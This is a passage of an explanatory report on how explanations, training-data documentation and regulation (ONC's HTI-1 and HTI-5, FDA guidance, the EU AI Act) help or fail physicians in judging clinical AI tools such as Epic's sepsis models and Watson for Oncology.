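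Expertise does not offer complete protection, though. In another study that Jackson and colleagues cite, experts who found explanations useful performed worse. Comparing average results for experts and beginners would miss this difference among experts. It is unclear whether the explanations caused the poorer performance or whether weaker experts were more inclined to find them useful.

The task may matter more than the expert's experience. An explanation can expose a mistake only if it shows the part of the system's work that contains the mistake, and if the expert can check that part. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) gives an example from cancer staging, in which radiologists use scans to decide how far a cancer has spread. One explanation highlighted the lesions the system had used, so radiologists could compare them with the scan and notice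 if the system had mistaken healthy tissue for a tumour. But if the system had found the right lesions and assigned the wrong stage, the highlighting did not show them where it had gone wrong.

A second explanation, which followed the steps of clinical reasoning, gained the most trust but took more effort to read. A third was so abstract that it often reduced trust. Radiologists who did detect errors in the system's overall decisions with this third explanation became less confident in the system, as they should have. If the hospital had chosen the most popular explanation, it would have picked the second without learning whether that one was best for catching errors.

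Checking the advice also has to be worth the effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by asking 731 participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was easy, participants could check the answer about as quickly without an explanation. When it was hard, an explanation that made the answer easier to check reduced over-reliance, but one that was hard to follow helped less. The participants were ordinary people solving puzzles for money, but the result fits the medical evidence. The psychologist at the Danish clinic who had overlooked a patient's answer about a phobia could confirm it in seconds, whereas an intensive care doctor cannot easily confirm how much a patient's blood pressure should have influenced a suggested dose.

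The two imaging studies that reduced uncritical acceptance also gave physicians something to compare. In one, Federico Cabitza and colleagues showed ten clinicians explanations for and against a diagnosis. The clinicians became more accurate, and their trust more closely matched whether the advice was correct. In the other, the same group showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heat map. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most clearly. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives makes clinicians think, whereas they can look at a heat map passively.

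That is plausible, but there is less evidence for example-based explanations than the review suggests. The two studies had 26 participants in total and came from overlapping research teams. In the review's largest and most rigorous study, 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heat map and said they understood them better. But those participants had no medical expertise, so their preferences reveal little about what would help a radiologist reject a wrong diagnosis.

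### Beyond the first few cases

Most of these experiments are short. The clinicians in the respiratory failure study saw six AI predictions, the dermatologists 16 images and the neurosurgeons 25 scans. A physician who uses the same system every day may learn which explanations accompany its mistakes, or may stop reading explanations because most are routine. Ud Din and colleagues found no imaging study that followed clinicians for long enough to show whether either happens.

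The gap is not specific to explanations. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine, and only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. They divide the total effect of assistance at a given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

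The immediate effect of assistance is its effect on someone who receives it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between having had assistance all along and receiving it for the first time now. Suppose explanations prevent five errors per 100 cases when physicians first see them, but physicians who have used them for six months read them so carelessly that four of those five errors return. The total benefit is then one error prevented per 100 cases, but a short experiment would measure a benefit of five.

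Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the parts separately by starting and stopping assistance at different times for different people, while some have it throughout and others never do. Hospitals could use the same design for explanations by giving every physician the AI advice and varying only the period in which each one also sees explanations. They could then test whether physicians who lose the explanations after several months have learned to recognise the system's mistakes themselves.

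## What training data documentation tells an expert

Documentation describes a model and its data as a whole, so a physician can read it once, before using the model with any patient. It covers training data and validation, the topics that mattered most to the professionals Desmoulin interviewed. Computer scientists have devised several formats for recording this information, and medical researchers have adapted them.

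### Datasheets, labels and cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a datasheet for a dataset, the creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses it suits, and who distributes and maintains it. The questions include whether the cases are a sample from a larger set, whether any such sample is representative, and how the dataset divides into groups such as age bands. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also wanted dataset creators to write the answers themselves rather than automate them, because the work makes creators think about their choices.

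*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions in a datasheet and describes two alternatives. Data statements are for language data and record the language variety and who the speakers were. These details would matter for software that transcribes consultations, since it may do badly with accents missing from its training data. Dataset nutrition labels are mostly numerical and show how often each value occurs and which values occur together, such as particular ages and diagnoses.

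A model card describes the finished model instead of the data. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), it records performance, intended use and limitations, along with basic details such as the developer, date and version. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the usual reference formats are still model cards and datasheets, along with data cards, which serve the teams that work with a dataset.

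Datasheets are written for people who build models, and three health formats adapt the idea to medicine. *Healthsheet* (2022), by Negar Rostamzadeh and colleagues, adds questions about health data, such as which devices took the measurements and how subjective the labels are. The Model Facts label, which Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed in 2020, is a one-page summary for clinicians. It covers what the model predicts, where its training data came from, how well it performed, how to use it and when not to. The STANDING Together recommendations (2024), from an international group, call for people who compile health datasets to report who is missing from them, and for developers to check how their models perform in groups at risk of harm.

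No documentation format has become standard in medicine. Brereton's 2023 review of 21 papers, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science*, found no consensus on best practice and described the available frameworks as fragmented.

### The entries a physician would use

A physician at the bedside needs only a few of these entries. A good example is the second version of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, sells the model to hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on local data at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, and tested it without showing clinicians the scores. Their paper contains enough detail to fill in a short label:

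| Entry | What the label would say | What a physician could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Who was included | Adults at two academic, five community and two small rural-type hospitals | The label gives no support for using the model on children |
| Where and when | About 250,000 visits to the same hospitals, January to May 2023 | The training data include no summer or autumn patients |
| How labels were made | An automatic rule (Sepsis-3) that looks for organ failure together with signs that staff suspected infection | Sepsis that nobody suspected doesn't count as sepsis |
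| Missing groups | Only one case of sepsis among 1,397 maternity admissions in the test | Nobody knows how well the model works for maternity patients |
| Intended use | A score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes | A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk |
| Validation | 198,494 visits, March to August 2024; AUC 0.89 | The figure depends on which patients are counted |

The last entry needs explaining. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. A model can easily rank such patients below the seriously ill, which raises the overall AUC. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. A physician on a ward would need this lower figure, and a label that gave only the overall AUC would mislead them.

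The results also depended on how sepsis was defined. For the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.94 with the definition used for American hospital quality reporting and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. A performance figure therefore means little unless the label also defines the condition.

### Why disease frequency matters

Suppose two clinics each give 1,000 patients a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The disease affects 10% of patients in the first clinic and 1% in the second.

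| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| True positives | 90 | 9 |
| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| Positive results that are right | 50% | 8.3% |
| Negative results that are right | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The share of positive results that are right is called the positive predictive value. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *f* the frequency of the disease, it equals

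*sf* / [*sf* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)]

A physician in the second clinic who treated every positive result as a diagnosis would be wrong eleven times out of twelve, even though the label's figures of 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity were accurate. To correct for this, the physician needs to know how common the disease is locally, which the hospital may know but the developer usually doesn't.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one place to another, and often they do not. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model at four American health systems, setting the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Alerts were right 20% of the time at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 13% at the University of Michigan, even though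 sepsis was less than half as common in Cleveland (1.8% of visits, against 4.1%), which by itself would make alerts there right less often. The difference arose because specificity was 96% in Cleveland and 83% in Michigan. One likely reason is that more of Cleveland's cases began in the emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict. Experts therefore need a local test of the model as well as the disease frequency.

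### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Its information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports their result, an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 12% of alerts were correct, not much better than the 7% a physician would get by picking patients at random. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 that staff had not already treated with timely antibiotics.

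Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the gap came largely from how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic took its cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Wong and colleagues add that antibiotics were among the model's inputs. A physician who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, and so learns nothing from an alert based on that order.

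Better documentation would have told physicians that the training cases came from billing codes, that onset was defined as the time treatment began, and that the inputs included antibiotics. They would then have had good reason to doubt that the model gave early warning. Epic could even have published the calculation. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it was opaque mostly because Epic kept it secret for commercial reasons.

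But documentation could not have included the 0.63 figure, because nobody knew it until the Michigan researchers ran their test. That figure also would not have been right for every other hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* looked beyond sepsis and found that Epic's models generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own reports, and that their results varied widely.

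Epic disputed the Michigan study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said the two sides used different definitions of when sepsis begins, without accusing the company of a false calculation. An information sheet can therefore be accurate by its author's definitions and still mislead a physician about what the model can do.

The second version, from 2022, addressed several of these faults, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. They cite a video meeting with Epic staff for the company's figures. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic's customers can get full details of the model's development. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

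### Watson for Oncology away from New York

Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for suggesting cancer treatments, and IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries. *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China* (Zhou et al., 2019) compared its suggestions with the treatments 362 Chinese patients had received. The two agreed for 96% of patients with ovarian cancer but only 12% of those with stomach cancer.

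Zhou and colleagues suspected that the main reasons were differences in how common the cancers are and which drugs are available. For example, physicians in East Asia often treat stomach cancer with S-1, a chemotherapy drug that American regulators have not approved, so a system trained on practice in New York is unlikely to recommend it.

Watson's rate of agreement with specialists does not prove whether its suggestions were right. In a 2018 study at an Indian hospital, Somashekhar and colleagues compared Watson's suggestions for 638 breast cancers with the decisions of a panel of specialists. The two matched in 73% of cases at first. When the panel reconsidered the disputed cases without seeing Watson's suggestions, agreement rose to 93%. Part of the initial disagreement arose because treatment had changed since the original decisions.

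A short document on the training data could have warned hospitals about much of this. IBM advertised Memorial Sloan Kettering's role, so buyers knew where Watson had been trained, but they were less likely to know what the training consisted of. In 2018 the news site STAT reported, from internal IBM documents, that the center's specialists had trained Watson largely on invented patients, and that its suggestions reflected the preferences of a few specialists for each type of cancer. An oncologist who read this would treat a suggestion as the opinion of a small group in New York, and would not expect it to draw on thousands of patients' outcomes or to allow for local drugs and costs.

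The document would not have shown whether patients in China or India would live longer if their physicians followed Watson. That requires a study of patients' outcomes, and agreement rates can't replace one. An oncologist also could not have learned from the document why Watson recommended one treatment over another for a particular patient.

### What documentation leaves out

Documentation can remove access opacity, but not inference or training opacity. It also describes groups rather than individual patients. A perfect label for Epic's first model would show that one alert in eight is correct, but the physician would still have to work out which of the eight patients has sepsis. Breaking the results down by age or ward narrows the group, but it also means each figure is based on fewer cases. Among maternity patients, for example, there was only one case of sepsis.

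Documentation can also repeat the faults of the labels it describes. Developers call the labels they treat as correct the "ground truth". For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it. The managers came to see that the labels themselves were uncertain. In practice, experts deal with that uncertainty by drawing on other evidence, which the tools lacked. A datasheet might truthfully state that three radiologists labelled every image, but to judge the labels, a physician would also need to know how often the three disagreed and whether anyone had checked their answers against a biopsy or the patient's later course.

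The reader of a datasheet usually also has to trust the person who wrote it. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

Updates make documents out of date, and local retraining makes the problem worse, because when each hospital trains its own copy of a model, the vendor's document describes only the common design. In the study by Wong and colleagues, catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A physician who moved from Michigan to Emory would worry about a patient with a score of 20, even though that score is well below Emory's threshold. Only the hospital can write the document this physician needs, and it has to revise it after each retraining.

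Epic advises against relying on scores from the second version of its sepsis model during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and had no blood count available. Emergency physicians would benefit from seeing Epic's warning on the screen, because without it they may take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

Developers of general language models disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on what they disclose, found that training data was one of the subjects companies were most secretive about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. This secrecy makes test results harder to interpret. A high score on a medical exam may partly reflect memory if the exam's questions and answers were in the training text, and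 outsiders cannot check whether they were. Full disclosure would help researchers search for such overlaps, but no physician could read trillions of words or infer from them how the model will answer a question about a rare kidney disease. Tests on new clinical cases would be more useful to physicians.

### Experiments with explanations of the data

Researchers have also shown users documentation on screen. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) rewrote parts of a datasheet for ordinary users as short questions and answers about how developers collected the data, who was in it, which uses it suited and what problems it had. In a pilot study with 17 people, participants found the entries on the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance less useful, so Anik and Bunt removed them.

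In the main study, 27 people read descriptions of four imaginary systems, including one that recommended bail decisions and one that assessed university applications. Two of the descriptions contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples and unbalanced groups. Participants trusted those two systems less, giving them a median score of 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 31 for the others. Eighteen of the 27 said the make-up of the training population influenced them most. Experience with machine learning made no significant difference to their ratings, which suggests that a physician could use such a description without training in computing.

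However, five participants said they trusted a system more simply because it had a description. The study also had no comparison group without descriptions, and no participant had to make a decision using a system's advice.

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, discuss a later experiment in which 32 people saw short or detailed descriptions of training data. The detailed versions took more mental effort, but participants preferred them, trusted the systems more and felt they understood them better. Participants also read selectively. Anik and Bunt warn that people given more detail may overestimate their understanding. Their experiment could not rule this out because it had no reliable measure of how much participants understood.

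In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) compared explanations of data with explanations of a model. They asked 70 healthcare workers, including nurses, paramedics and trainees, to improve a model that predicts diabetes by changing its training data. Participants could remove an input or exclude patients, such as those over a certain age, then retrain the model. One group saw information about the data, such as the spread of each measurement, extreme values and an overall quality score. A second saw the model's most important inputs and the rules that best summarised its predictions. A third saw both sets of information. Everyone had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy.

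The group with both kinds of information achieved significantly higher accuracy than the data group or the model group, which did not differ significantly from each other. In the group with both, 16 of the 18 members improved the model, and members found the task more demanding than the other participants did. When participants changed the data by hand, 64% of attempts in the data group raised accuracy, compared with 46% in the model group. Bhattacharya and colleagues also report that 59% of the data group and 40% of the model group improved the model, but these percentages fit the stated group sizes only if they are swapped. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or understanding.

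Interviews with 30 more healthcare workers gave clearer support for providing information about the data. Sixteen said that explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. One nurse already knew that glucose matters most in diabetes, so a chart ranking it first added little. Information about the data could reveal something new. For example, an implausible number of zeros among the measurements made one participant suspect a fault in the system rather than a problem with the patients. However, 13 of the 30 thought that details of data problems mattered more to medical researchers than to people caring for patients.

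That reservation is reasonable, because repairing a model is a developer's task, and a physician usually has to decide whether to follow its advice. All 768 patients in the diabetes dataset were women over 21 of Pima (Native American) heritage. A participant could raise the model's accuracy on these patients without making it any safer for a man in Slovenia, where the study took place. For a physician treating that man, one line about who was in the data would probably be more useful than the rest of the dashboard.

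Neither *EXMOS* nor the studies by Anik and Bunt measured how often people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. A direct test would show all physicians the same predictions, give a random half of them a short label as well, and include patients from groups listed on the label as ones the model handles badly. If the label works, physicians who have read it should overrule the model more often for those patients and no more often for the rest.

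## Whether documentation is required, written and read

A one-page label on a sepsis model is useful only if the vendor writes it and someone at the hospital reads it. For almost two years, American regulations have required many vendors to provide something similar. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026, partly because the office that introduced it found no evidence that anyone was reading what the vendors provided.

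### Thirty-one facts about each model

That office is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services. It runs the programme that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals use certified software, so the conditions reach most of the market. In late 2023 ONC completed a rule called HTI-1. It contained what The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

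From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required certified software to offer its users 31 "source attributes" for every predictive tool the developer supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, summarises these attributes, which include who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation results, and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the descriptions had to be in plain language, and that users had to be able to reach them on the screen, by drilling down or through a link. ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and vendors for the source attributes.

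Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software. If the emergency physician's hospital bought its X-ray model from a separate company, the requirement did not cover it. But it covered many widely used models, because most American hospitals that use predictive AI get at least some of it from the company that sells them their record system.

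### ONC's reasons for ending the requirement

In December 2025 ONC proposed a further rule, HTI-5, which would remove the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. One reason it gave in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, was that President Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety and told agencies to review any rules that followed from it. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before the revoked order, but considered the two similar in aim.

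The other reasons are claims about what happened in hospitals and companies:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes while caring for patients.
- The expected benefits had not appeared. ONC had once estimated that openness about sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals would choose better ones.
- Record companies had to meet the requirement, while other technology companies selling similar AI did not.
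- The work was a burden that slowed innovation.

ONC's evidence for the first claim is an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that make health record software. The association sent it less than four months after the requirement took effect. Its members know their customers well, but they also paid for writing the attributes.

ONC added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also knew of no hospital that had removed a poor algorithm or tested one locally because of the attributes. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect hospitals and professionals to find the information valuable.

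This is weak support for the claim that nobody read the attributes, because ONC doesn't cite any attempt to find out. Software companies can count how often people use a feature, and elsewhere in the same proposal ONC cites such counts to show that clinicians routinely merge outside records into patients' files. Epic reported that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications this way. ONC could have asked for a similar count of clicks on the source attributes, which would have tested the claim directly.

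The lack of reported benefits after one year is also hard to interpret, because a hospital would have had to read the attributes, reject or test a model, and then publish an account of what it had done. But the supporters of the requirement didn't produce a usage count either. The experiments described earlier give little reason to think that busy physicians would read 31 entries, so ONC may well be right about use at the bedside.

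### Comments against removal

The California Department of Justice (2026) replied to each of these reasons in a public comment. Its strongest evidence comes from an inquiry into racial bias in commercial software used by hospitals, which the state's Attorney General began in August 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built the models, and said that the companies treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether this had reduced bias.

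These answers describe access opacity, and they came from hospitals as organisations, not from physicians during a shift. The inquiry began more than two years before the attributes became available, so it shows a need for information but not that the attributes met it.

The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This is even weaker evidence that people read documentation than ONC's letter from the vendors is that they don't. Members of a group that promotes responsible AI are likely to favour transparency, and people can value a document they never open. The coalition has since put its own model cards into use in 36 health systems, which at least suggests that some organisations want them enough to take part.

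The letter's legal point is more persuasive. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, health providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. A hospital cannot do this for a secret model unless the vendor discloses the inputs. HTI-1 required electronic health record companies to disclose this information to hospitals. Without that rule, a hospital loses a guaranteed source of the information it still needs to meet its duty.

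California also argued that if physicians found the attributes hard to use, ONC should revise them instead of abolishing them. ONC's proposal doesn't discuss a shorter version. ONC could have kept the handful of entries on patients, labels, inputs and validation, and dropped the rest.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the comments on this part of the proposal opposed removal, and some pointed out that the real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with it. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter's account of the decision, reports that ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), presents the changes overall as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give hospitals more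 choice. The department expects the whole rule to save about $1.55 billion, but the source attributes account for only part of that. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

ONC did give way to comments on its 13 privacy and security criteria. It had planned to remove them all, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were especially worried because they have the least power to make vendors include such features in a contract. The same argument applies to documentation. A large academic hospital can refuse to buy a model until the vendor describes the training data, but a rural hospital with 25 beds probably has to accept what it is offered.

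### Software that a professional can check

The FDA is in the same department as ONC, but its policy rests on the opposite assumption about readers. To qualify for the exemption from device regulation described at the start, software must allow a professional to independently review the basis for its advice, and must support the professional's judgment without replacing it. It must also work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and cannot analyse medical images or raw signals such as heart tracings.

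The FDA guidance of January 2026 recommends how a developer can make independent review possible. The software or its labelling should state the intended use, users and patients, and identify the inputs and how to obtain them. It should also describe in plain language:

- the general method, for example a summary of clinical studies, an expert panel or machine learning;
- the data behind it, in enough detail for professionals to judge whether their own patients resemble those in the data;
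- the results of validation studies, including any groups in which the developer has not tested the algorithm or in which its performance varies widely.

The FDA expects software that gives advice on a patient to point out anything that might affect that advice, such as a missing or unexpected test result. This applies whether or not the software is complex or proprietary. The FDA also warns against overloading users, and suggests putting the facts most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available.

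An invented example in the guidance shows how much detail the FDA expects. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written report and the patient's record. The vendor states the program's purpose, users and patients, discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and summarizes its performance. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device, because the physician can't tell which items in the record it considers or which variables most influenced its advice for this patient. The physician also can't tell whether the vendor kept the development and validation cases separate, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.

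The first two faults are gaps in documentation, and the last is a missing explanation. The FDA treats documentation and explanations as part of the basis for a recommendation. It doesn't require anyone to be able to follow the model's full calculation, so a developer could in principle meet the criterion with an opaque model. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

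Urgency can rule out the exemption, however good the documentation is. The FDA considers that a professional making a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Software that analyses patient records and raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. A program that estimates the long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure and smoking history may be exempt, but one that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours is not.

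The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what software is *intended to enable*, regardless of whether professionals review anything. ONC may be right that clinicians seldom read such information, in which case an exempt program can meet the FDA's criterion while physicians rely on the program almost completely. The guidance suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information, but such tests would not show how often users look at it during ordinary work.

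Nonalgorithmic argues that once HTI-5 takes effect, the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal minimum for many tools outside the FDA's review. This overlooks that diagnostic and treatment software must make the basis for its recommendations available to stay outside that review. But developers normally decide for themselves whether their products qualify, so the FDA may never see what they disclosed. The FDA's test doesn't cover administrative tools, such as a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments.

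### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires different documents for different readers. It places its main duties on providers of high-risk systems. These include most diagnostic software, because medical device law requires independent assessors to approve it. The Act also lists high-risk uses such as triaging emergency patients, assessing people's creditworthiness and some work by courts and police.

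Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before selling a system and to keep it up to date. It covers the system's design and testing, and how the training data were obtained, selected and labelled. Regulators and assessors can use it to check whether the system complies with the Act. The Act doesn't entitle a hospital to the whole file, and a physician normally won't see it.

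Under Article 13, the hospital receives instructions for use. These must be concise, correct and clear, and must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may be risky to use. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients and relevant information about the training and test data. The hospital must follow the instructions and assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee the system. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that those people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard its output.

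None of this obliges a provider to show a physician why one X-ray scored 0.82. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain outputs, but only "where applicable". The Act's explicit right to an explanation, in Article 86, belongs to people affected by a decision, who can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, not medical devices as such, so it may apply to a person refused a loan but usually not to a patient whose X-ray was misread.

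The Act's duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly. European device law already requires technical files and instructions for use, but it has no specific provisions on training data.

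| Requirement | Main reader | What the reader receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONC source attributes | Users of certified record software | 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied with it | In force from January 2025; ends 28 December 2026 |
| FDA test for exempt software | The health professional | Inputs, method, data, validation and gaps in the patient's data | Guidance since January 2026; not binding |
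| AI Act technical documentation | Regulators and assessors | A full file on design, data and testing | August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act instructions for use | The hospital and its staff | Purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight | August 2028 for medical devices |

### What vendors write down

A requirement to document a model doesn't guarantee a useful document. Audits of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device have found that they often leave out facts a physician would need. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices. For 93 of them, the summary did not report a test at more than one site, and for 59 it did not give the number of patients in the test. All but four devices had only retrospective studies, which use past cases.

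Later audits covered more devices and found similar gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) covers 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the validation study, and 81.6% left out their ages. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scores 1,012 devices out of 17 on what their summaries disclose. The average was 3.3, and it had risen by less than one point since the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published principles for good practice in 2021. More than half of the summaries contained no measure of performance.

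These audits measure what the public can see. A company may have given the FDA far more than appears in the summary, and a hospital may receive a detailed manual after it signs a contract. But a hospital comparing products before buying one may have little information beyond what is public.

European products are not clearly better documented. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), by Jana Fehr and colleagues, assessed the public documentation of 14 radiology products on sale in Europe. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%, and information on training data and on limits to use was often missing. Published studies can fill some of these gaps. In 2021, Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues found that 64 of 100 such products had no peer-reviewed evidence that they worked. A repeat of the study four years later found that about a third of 173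 products had none, so the evidence has improved considerably, although vendors' own documents remain incomplete.

In the closest audit to the American experiment, *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (2022), Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared Epic's documents for 12 of its models with published reporting guidelines. The median document contained 39% of the applicable items. The audit predated HTI-1. Repeating it in 2025 would have shown whether the rule made the documents more complete, but ONC's proposal cites no such comparison.

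Developers who publish models freely also tend to omit the less flattering parts of the documentation. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers completed the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A hospital would need the last two most. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards. This suggests that some people choosing a model read its card, though they are mostly developers, not physicians.

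### The committee and the bedside

Hospitals decide whether to use a model long before physicians see its scores. A purchasing or safety committee can ask for missing information, insist on a local test, choose the threshold or reject the product, none of which a physician can do while a patient is waiting.

Having a committee review the documentation would also take less time than having every physician read it. Suppose a hospital has 500 physicians and 20 predictive tools, and reading the attributes of one tool takes five minutes. If every physician read everything once, it would take about 833 hours, and they would have to repeat some of the work after each update. A committee of six could spend two hours each on every tool and take 240 hours in total. Its members could include a statistician, and they would have time to compare the vendor's claims with the hospital's own results.

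Some faults are visible only when an institution reviews a system's documentation. California's letter describes an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study in *Science* found that it used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them and the algorithm underestimated their needs. A nurse looking at one patient's score would probably not have noticed this. A committee that read the entry "predicts future health costs" would have had good reason to ask whether cost was a fair measure of need.

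Other tools make predictions that physicians do not consult before treating patients. The University of California, San Francisco, reported bias in a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots. In practice, clinics double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often than others. Low readership among clinicians is therefore not a reason to leave such a model undocumented.

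ONC's main argument concerns what clinicians do during care, so it is much weaker if the committee is the proper reader. ONC also said that it had no evidence of administrators using the attributes, but a committee might read them once, before buying a tool, and leave no public record of it.

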